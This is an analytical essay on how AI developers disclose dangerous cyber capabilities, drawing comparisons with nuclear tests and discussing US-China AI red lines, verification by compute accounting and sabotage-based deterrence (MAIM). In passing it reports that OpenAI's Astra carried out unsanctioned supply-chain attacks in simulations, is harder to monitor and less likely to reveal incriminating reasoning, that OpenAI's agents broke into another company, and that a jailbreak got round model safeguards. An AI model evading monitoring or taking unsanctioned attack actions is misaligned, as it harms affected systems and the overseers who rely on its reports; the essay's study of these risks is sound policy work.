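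For some of the secret flaws, Anthropic published a *hash*, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the document, or later produce a different document with the same string. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had it in April. Carlini and colleagues promise to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker, and concede that until then the documents could be empty. This method suits a company that can wait some months to be believed, but not a state that has to convince its enemy at once in a crisis.

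The commercial side of the announcement was modest at first. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. After the free use, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) the model reads and $125 per million it writes.

The political effect was quick. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell hastily called in finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks (GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*). On 17 April the administration met Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and softened its tone towards him. The White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from about 50 companies to 120 (Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). On 6 May Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, said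 the government might require proof that future models were safe before release, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)).

Trump called off an order of this kind on 21 May. A later order asked only for a voluntary framework. Under that framework, according to Lawfare, a developer could ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* notes that the order expressly states that it does not authorize mandatory requirements.

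### Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before.

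OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level. Astra had broken through a hardened web browser, so that opening a single file let it run commands on the underlying computer. It had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. India declared itself a nuclear weapon state in the hope of gaining privileges, whereas OpenAI's declaration only placed duties on the company, under rules that it had written and could change.

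Irregular, a security laboratory that worked with OpenAI, ran the main outside check of Astra's skills. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and Astra did not succeed against a fully hardened target.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leaves out the names of the products that the model broke into, their exact settings and how the exploits work, because some systems may still lack a fix. OpenAI also withheld a fuller internal report on its safeguards because parts of it could help attackers. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

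OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the declaration, and by the end of the month had used it to build a line of always-on agents called dots. On 28 September AISI published its finding that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on a target through software it depends on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best follows what people intend. The two statements rest on different tests, so both could be accurate, but OpenAI no longer controlled what the public was told about its model.

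The tests behind the two announcements vary a good deal in how large a jump they show:

| Test | Who ran it | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, from several hundred attempts | Carlini and colleagues, for Anthropic | 2 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 181 (Mythos Preview) |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step network attack | AISI | 16 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 22 (Mythos Preview) |
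| Challenges solved on real systems, out of 226 | Irregular | 34 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 86 (Astra) |
| Average success in long attack scenarios | Irregular | 27% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 59% (Astra) |

The developer's own test shows by far the largest jump, but it used a test version of Firefox without the browser's main protective layer. The outside tests still show real progress.

### Doubt, copying and patches

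A state gains most by revealing a weapon that its rivals doubt. By that measure, Anthropic had much to gain, because Mythos Preview was not on general sale and few outsiders could try it. The AISI results gave banks and governments evidence they could act on, beyond the company's own claim. OpenAI had less doubt to remove because it was about to sell Astra, and rivals and researchers could then buy access and test the model themselves, though with the safeguards switched on.

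The danger Allison and Herzog raised about secret weapons, that disclosure helps rivals copy them, looks small here. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not train the model for these skills. They came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which every leading developer is pursuing. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that by May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded on 71.4 per cent of AISI's expert tasks, slightly more than Mythos Preview. OpenAI could hardly have built that ability from an announcement made a few weeks earlier. Models that anyone can download are further behind. In mid-2026 AISI put their lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

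Anthropic may have helped attackers more than it helped rival developers by publishing what the work cost. A thousand runs against OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, and one complete exploit for Linux took under a day and cost less than $2,000. This showed that such attacks don't need a government's budget.

Countermeasures can give a government a reason to hide a capability, but they give an AI developer a reason to reveal one. American leaders hid their submarine tracking so that the Soviets would not respond. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted its "adversary", the makers of flawed software, to respond as fast as possible. It chose a limited release to give defenders a head start before similar models became widely available. In the earlier formula for the gain from revealing a weapon, K was the loss to countermeasures. For a developer K is negative, meaning that countermeasures are a benefit,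 because its customers run the software that gets patched and it would share the blame if criminals used its model to attack them.

A published patch also helps attackers because it shows where the flaw was, and Mythos Preview could turn a patch into a working exploit with no human help. Anyone slow to install the update is then worse off than before. Carlini and colleagues therefore urge software users to install updates faster. The same risk gives both companies a good reason to announce the general ability while hiding the details of each flaw. Holmes's navy similarly advertises its missile's range but hides its technical data, though its aim is to protect the missile, while the companies' aim is to protect software users from attack.

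### Penalties and audiences

OpenAI's finding brought delays and extra computing work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Monitoring the models for dangerous behaviour used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI reported on 1 September that it had restarted the large run on 28 August. These burdens resulted more from the capability itself and the Hugging Face incident than from the decision to talk about it. OpenAI would have faced the same burdens if it had followed its own rules without announcing anything. Publicity mainly made it harder for the company to break those rules unnoticed.

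Anthropic received the heaviest government penalty. On 12 June the US government ordered it to block foreign nationals from using two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The order covered even Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June.

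The Hacker News links the order to a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and the order applied to models already on sale, so it should not be read as punishment for the April announcement. The announcement may still have mattered, because it led officials to see such models as a security problem. The ban lasted two and a half weeks, which was mild compared with the American sanctions on India after its 1998 nuclear tests. But developers could not have known in advance that it would be mild, and for a few weeks in May compulsory vetting looked possible.

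Prestige brings in customers, investors and recruits. The April announcement lists some of the world's largest companies as partners and gives the price they will pay once the free credits run out. Carlini and colleagues end their technical account with job openings for security researchers and engineers. Neither company's announcement addresses investors, and how much their opinion mattered is uncertain, but a claim to lead the industry is unlikely to hurt a company that needs to raise money. Anthropic also had the US government in mind, arguing that the new abilities are another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI, a policy that would benefit the company.

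### Where a government would keep quiet

A government that uses such a model for spying or sabotage faces the old problem in its old form. Every flaw that somebody patches is a way in that it has lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's unknown flaws are worth 10 a month to an intelligence service. If the service says nothing, it keeps this advantage until other people have models that find the same flaws. If it announces, its adversary patches in earnest and the advantage ends after two months. With T as the number of months until others catch up,

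Loss from announcing = 10 × (T − 2)

AISI found that downloadable models trail by 4 to 7 months, and with a lag that long the service loses 20 to 50 by announcing. It should therefore stay silent unless the announcement brings at least that much in deterrence or prestige. If a rival catches up within two months, as OpenAI roughly did with Mythos Preview, the service loses nothing by announcing. Quick copying makes secrecy less valuable, and a government that expects it has reason to use its capabilities early.

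Governments also have to defend their banks, hospitals and power grids, and in this their interests match the developers'. Bessent told a public forum in April that Anthropic's model was "very powerful". AISI, a government body, published its results along with advice to organisations on basic security. So the same government may want to warn its public about an ability and hide what its spies do with it.

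American officials could not have kept this ability secret. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* observes that developers, not the federal government, are setting the pace of the technology and shaping the policy debate. That leaves officials to argue about access, as the White House did over the 120 companies. When Trump called off the vetting order, he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" (Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026)). He claimed a lead without demonstrating it, and a Chinese official would learn more from AISI's scores.

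Proposals for American policy lean towards saying less. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, wants the United States to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging its AI systems by threatening responses such as sanctions. It recommends a detailed, mostly classified document for officials and a short public one that is deliberately less specific. South African officials similarly agreed on a threshold for revealing their country's bombs but did not publish it. The agenda is about announcing threats, which is easier than announcing capabilities because a threat gives a rival nothing to patch or copy.

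Proof that a state has a powerful AI system could provoke an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state, A, that is heading for a "decisive strategic advantage" from AI. A rival, B, does not know whether A would use that advantage to override B's sovereignty, and may attack first to prevent this. The paper adapts games by the political scientist James Fearon in which a defender tries to prove that it is willing to fight, so that A instead has to prove that it is willing to hold back.

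The paper examines four ways a state can make its signals credible. It can *tie its hands*, so that it will suffer a loss if it later breaks its word. It can *sink costs*, taking a loss now whatever happens later. It can also accept *installment costs*, which it bears over time, or *reducible costs*, which it can partly recover later. North Korea's 2006 promise never to use nuclear weapons first used none of these methods.

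If B's fear is the main danger, a demonstration of capability alone makes matters worse, because B learns that A is strong but not what A intends. This is a model, and nobody has observed a state in A's position. But it suggests a reason for silence that Anthropic and OpenAI don't have, which is to avoid provoking an attack, since a government is unlikely to attack a company for finding flaws in Firefox. A company working on something that a rival government feared much more might have to consider that risk.

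### "Companies are not states"

An AI company has no territory to defend and no enemy to deter, so the most important reason states have for showing or hiding a weapon does not apply to it. The history of Kargil or the 1973 war is therefore no guide to whether Anthropic should publish its evaluations. The remaining considerations are prestige, penalties and the effect on defenders. They make a company more like India's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), which also wanted a success to show, than like the Indian government.

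A company is also worse at keeping secrets than Israel is. It has no military censor, its employees can leave for competitors, and it makes money by selling access to models whose capabilities it might want to hide. Even Mythos Preview, which had a short list of approved users, reportedly reached some unauthorized ones. A company can therefore hardly hide the capabilities of a model on general sale for long. It can do so much more easily with a model it uses only internally, because no customer can test it.

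Another problem with the objection is that when an American company announces what its model can do, it informs foreign governments about American capabilities, whether or not Washington would have chosen to. India's leaders decided when their scientists could test, but no American official appears to have decided the date of Anthropic's announcement. The company had, however, been talking to officials about the model's offensive and defensive uses.

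### Are the announcements marketing?

Critics have a simpler explanation, that frightening claims are good marketing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes their argument that Anthropic may have exaggerated the danger, since GPT-5.5 is on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. The way the developers presented their models gives the critics some support. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* points out that Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model, the first time it had done this for a model it was not selling. OpenAI revealed Astra by announcing that the model had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems, and the cyber warning came five days later (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026)).

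The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence, though. Safeguards and patches may have worked, or criminals may be slow, and the absence bears on how dangerous the ability is rather than on whether the model has it. AISI found that the model does have it, at least against weakly defended networks. OpenAI also published findings that no advertiser would choose, including that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. The training pause is even better evidence because OpenAI gave up training time, although its agents had just broken into another company and it had other reasons to look careful.

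A claim made for marketing can still be true. India tested partly for prestige, and its fission bomb worked, but its claim about the hydrogen bomb went further than the evidence. AI developers' claims could be similarly mixed, so each needs its own check. The claim that Mythos Preview was a clear step up from earlier models is well supported because AISI ran its own tests. OpenAI's claim that Astra is Critical is less secure. The definition of Critical depends on success against hardened systems, and the public evidence of that success is OpenAI's description of attacks on unnamed products. Irregular saw no success against a fully hardened target, though it may have tried different targets or given the model less time. Until OpenAI can name the products, its evidence has much the same standing as the Indian scientists' rock samples.

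## What does the weapons record imply for international limits on AI?

The United States and China have agreed on at least two limits to military AI. In November 2024, they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Two years later, President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Limits like these are *red lines*, acts or capabilities that states or companies agree to avoid. A government could cross either one inside a computer, where seismic stations would not detect it. Others would have to learn of it from spies, leaks or the violator's admission.

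### Who would admit to crossing a red line?

North Korea tested and announced its bomb partly because other governments doubted it, and India announced its 1998 tests largely to gain status. Israel's enemies already believed in its bomb, and Israel wanted it as insurance, so an announcement would have brought penalties and little extra deterrence. The same motives should help predict who would admit to breaking an AI limit. A government has reason to admit it if it wants status or others don't take it seriously, but not if others already believe it has the capability or it only wants the capability in reserve.

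This prediction needs correcting, because most of the states that announced tests had broken no promise, at least by their own account. Governments accused of breaking a commitment have usually denied it, as South Africa did after the flash of 1979 and as China and Russia do now over small underground tests. Some of those denials may be true. But a state that wanted credit for a system forbidden by an AI agreement it had joined would probably leave the agreement first, so negotiators have reason to require long notice of withdrawal and to rule out a one-day exit like the one North Korea claimed from the NPT in 2003.

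A stored bomb deters only if an enemy believes it exists, but an AI model that finds software flaws or speeds up research is useful even in secret, and more useful for spying if nobody knows about it. States that break limits on AI should therefore be more secretive, on average, than those that break nuclear limits. A government that wants status could also claim a breach that never happened. North Korea's claim to have tested a hydrogen bomb in January 2016 met disbelief because the tremor was too small, but a false claim about an AI system might involve no physical signal that others could check.

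The table applies this reasoning to four possible limits. Only the last two resemble anything that the United States and China have agreed.

| Possible limit | Could outsiders notice a breach? | Would the violator gain by admitting it? |
|---|---|---|
| No sale of models above a set level of hacking ability | Yes, customers could test the model | Yes, through sales and prestige |
| No fully automated AI research | Perhaps, through spying | Not before its lead was safe, since a rival might attack |
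| No military decisions without humans | Rarely | No, it would only take the blame for mistakes |
| No AI in nuclear command | Rarely | Possibly, if it wanted enemies to fear automatic retaliation |

The last case resembles the Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. Letting a computer order retaliation would deter a government's enemies only if they knew about it, so the government might let the breach become known.

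### A patron that would rather not know

In 1969 the Nixon administration preferred not to establish officially that Israel had nuclear weapons, because doing so would have caused the administration trouble at home and abroad. An AI agreement would face the same problem whenever the violator was an ally of its strongest member. The problem would probably be worse if the violator were a company, because the government that had to report the breach would also benefit from the company's lead.

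AI companies are worse at keeping secrets than Israel, and Washington and Beijing would each gladly expose the other. A government could therefore do little to protect a company that was selling a forbidden model, but much more if only the company itself or an intelligence service used the model.

Harsh automatic penalties can make governments more inclined to stay silent about a suspected violation. Under the Glenn Amendment of 1977, Israel would have lost American aid if it had set off a nuclear explosion, which gave President Carter's officials another reason not to blame Israel for the flash of 1979. An AI agreement would be less vulnerable to this problem if its inspectors reported to several governments at once and if a finding led to consultations before sanctions. However, weaker penalties also deter less.

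### When others match a breach and when they condemn it

Pakistan could match India's tests within weeks because it already had a bomb. Few countries could have done that in 1998, but the leading AI powers are closer together in capability. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If either country announced that it had crossed a red line, the other would have the means and a strong domestic reason to follow.

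By contrast, Russia's destructive anti-satellite test in 2021 led the United States to promise not to hold such tests. Another 37 countries made the same promise, but Russia, China and India did not. The debris endangered everybody's satellites, including Russia's, and the United States gave up little because it already had a proven weapon. This suggests that states are more likely to respond to an announced breach with a norm if it visibly harms countries that had no part in it, and to copy it if it mainly gives the violator an advantage. Even a norm that forms this way may not bind the states that matter most.

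The closest parallel in AI was a company's demonstration rather than a breach. The Los Angeles Times reports that when American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Beijing saw American proposals for limits "as being a trap". The two governments began discussing an emergency channel again in the spring of 2026, and officials said shared alarm over Anthropic's Mythos Preview had prompted the talks. The demonstration seems to have done more than years of warnings, although it has so far produced no firm limits.

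### Admitting it afterwards

South Africa revealed its nuclear bombs in 1993. By then it no longer had them, had broken no promise under the NPT, and expected inspectors or a new government to expose the programme anyway. An AI agreement could encourage similar disclosures by letting members declare past projects that it forbids, without penalty, when they join. The South African case suggests this would work best alongside inspections that make it risky to stay silent.

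Checking that an AI project has ended is harder, because a trained model is a file that can be copied, and watching a company delete one copy doesn't show whether others exist. Inspectors in South Africa could rely on an enrichment plant being unable to create uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is an account of computing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre runs 100,000 chips for 100 days, or 10 million chip-days, and its records account for 9.5 million. If a forbidden training run needs 2 million, the missing 500,000 are too few to hide one. David Albright's estimate for South Africa likewise left too little uranium unaccounted for to make another bomb.

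A given bomb design always needs the same amount of uranium, whereas better methods keep reducing the computing power an AI system needs. If the forbidden run needed only 400,000 chip-days a year later, the same gap in the records would be big enough to hide it. Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar point in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials by building its R1 model for much less than leading American models had cost, partly through better algorithms. Any limit based on computing power would need regular revision, and inspectors would be surer about recent projects than old ones.

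### Deterrence that depends on seeing

The best-known proposal for stopping a dangerous AI project abroad relies on sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* as *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state, so its rivals would attack the project before it was finished.

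The attacks would follow an escalation ladder. A rival would begin with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres if those failed, and finally wider hostilities. If every state expected this, none would gain by bidding for dominance. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at an *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. The scheme works only if rivals can see such a project in time and recognize what it is.

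Arnold doubts that states can judge a rival's progress in AI. Chips and data centres are visible but are poor guides to progress, breakthroughs can come suddenly, and many laboratories work at once. Spying on a rival's project is also hard to distinguish from stealing it. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to understate its progress, perhaps with false information, and an attacker could then miss a real project or hit a harmless one.

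Some invented numbers illustrate how common the second mistake could be. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has a forbidden project. Intelligence raises an alarm 80 per cent of the time if the project exists and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't.

Chance that an alarm is right = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30%

Seven in ten alarms would be false. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, about 81 per cent of alarms would be right.

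Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections, and expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, calls this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025). A threat needs a red line that the threatening state can monitor, but here the state would get the means of monitoring only after the threat had worked. MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. MIRI would rather draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, because outsiders can see both more easily.

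Other critics worry more about war. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also think that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. One of Peter Wildeford's objections in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is that it would be difficult to know who carried out an attack.

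Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say the scheme does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of losing the project deters by itself. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. They also argue that red lines need not be precise, noting that American generals have said, without giving an exact threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid.

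The reply about precision is only partly convincing, because with an AI project the doubt is about whether anyone has crossed the line at all. An enemy may not know how Washington would respond to an attack on the power grid, but Washington would know that the power was out.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM did not create the problem of visibility, but the nuclear record suggests that threats can make it worse. After American pressure stopped its test in 1995, India hid the preparations for its 1998 tests so well that Washington learned of them too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI data centres are too large and too hot to hide easily. But American intelligence knew about the Pokhran test site and still missed a nuclear device in one of its shafts in 1996, so seeing a site does not tell an observer what people are doing there.

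They also argue that a rival that protects its project and refuses inspections would confirm its hostile intentions. That inference can be wrong. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein was evasive about weapons he no longer had, and an AI developer might tighten its security only to keep out thieves.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep pace with each other in development and make their societies more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience to reduce the temptation to attack first. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify a war. His plan includes hiding and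 dispersing AI infrastructure, which would protect it but make it harder for a rival to know how far a project had got. That uncertainty would become a serious problem if superintelligence arrived faster than he expects.

Cold War submarines are a possible model for disclosing some facts about AI while hiding others. Each superpower knew roughly how many missile submarines the other had but not where they were. Governments could similarly declare how much computing power they use for training while keeping secret the details a saboteur would need. Rivals would still not know what the training was for.

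### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to tell each other

The United States and China announced an AI dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which differ mainly in that the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports a November speech in which Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

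At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi reached the agreement on human control of military AI that Bessent described. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks, but Chinese state media quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

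None of the reported terms obliges either government to disclose what its AI models can do. The exchange on testing would cover methods and need not include results. Incidents are the only subject on which the two governments have promised to inform each other, and they have not yet settled how. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted by VOA, said each country would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computers in either country.

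The North Korean tests help predict which incidents governments would report through the channel. North Korea gave China short notice of its first test, which Chinese monitors would have detected anyway. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing would know that something had happened, and Washington would have good reason to explain that it was an accident before Beijing retaliated. Washington would have no such reason to report an agent that escaped its controls in a laboratory and harmed nobody abroad, though the warning might be just as useful to Beijing. Domestic reporting rules would at least ensure that Washington knew about the laboratory escape, but it would still have to choose to tell Beijing.

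The promise about military decisions has no such channel. A commander could approve a machine's decision in a second, and an outsider could hardly tell that approval from a considered one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A written definition of human involvement would give each side a standard for checking its own forces, even if neither could inspect the other's.
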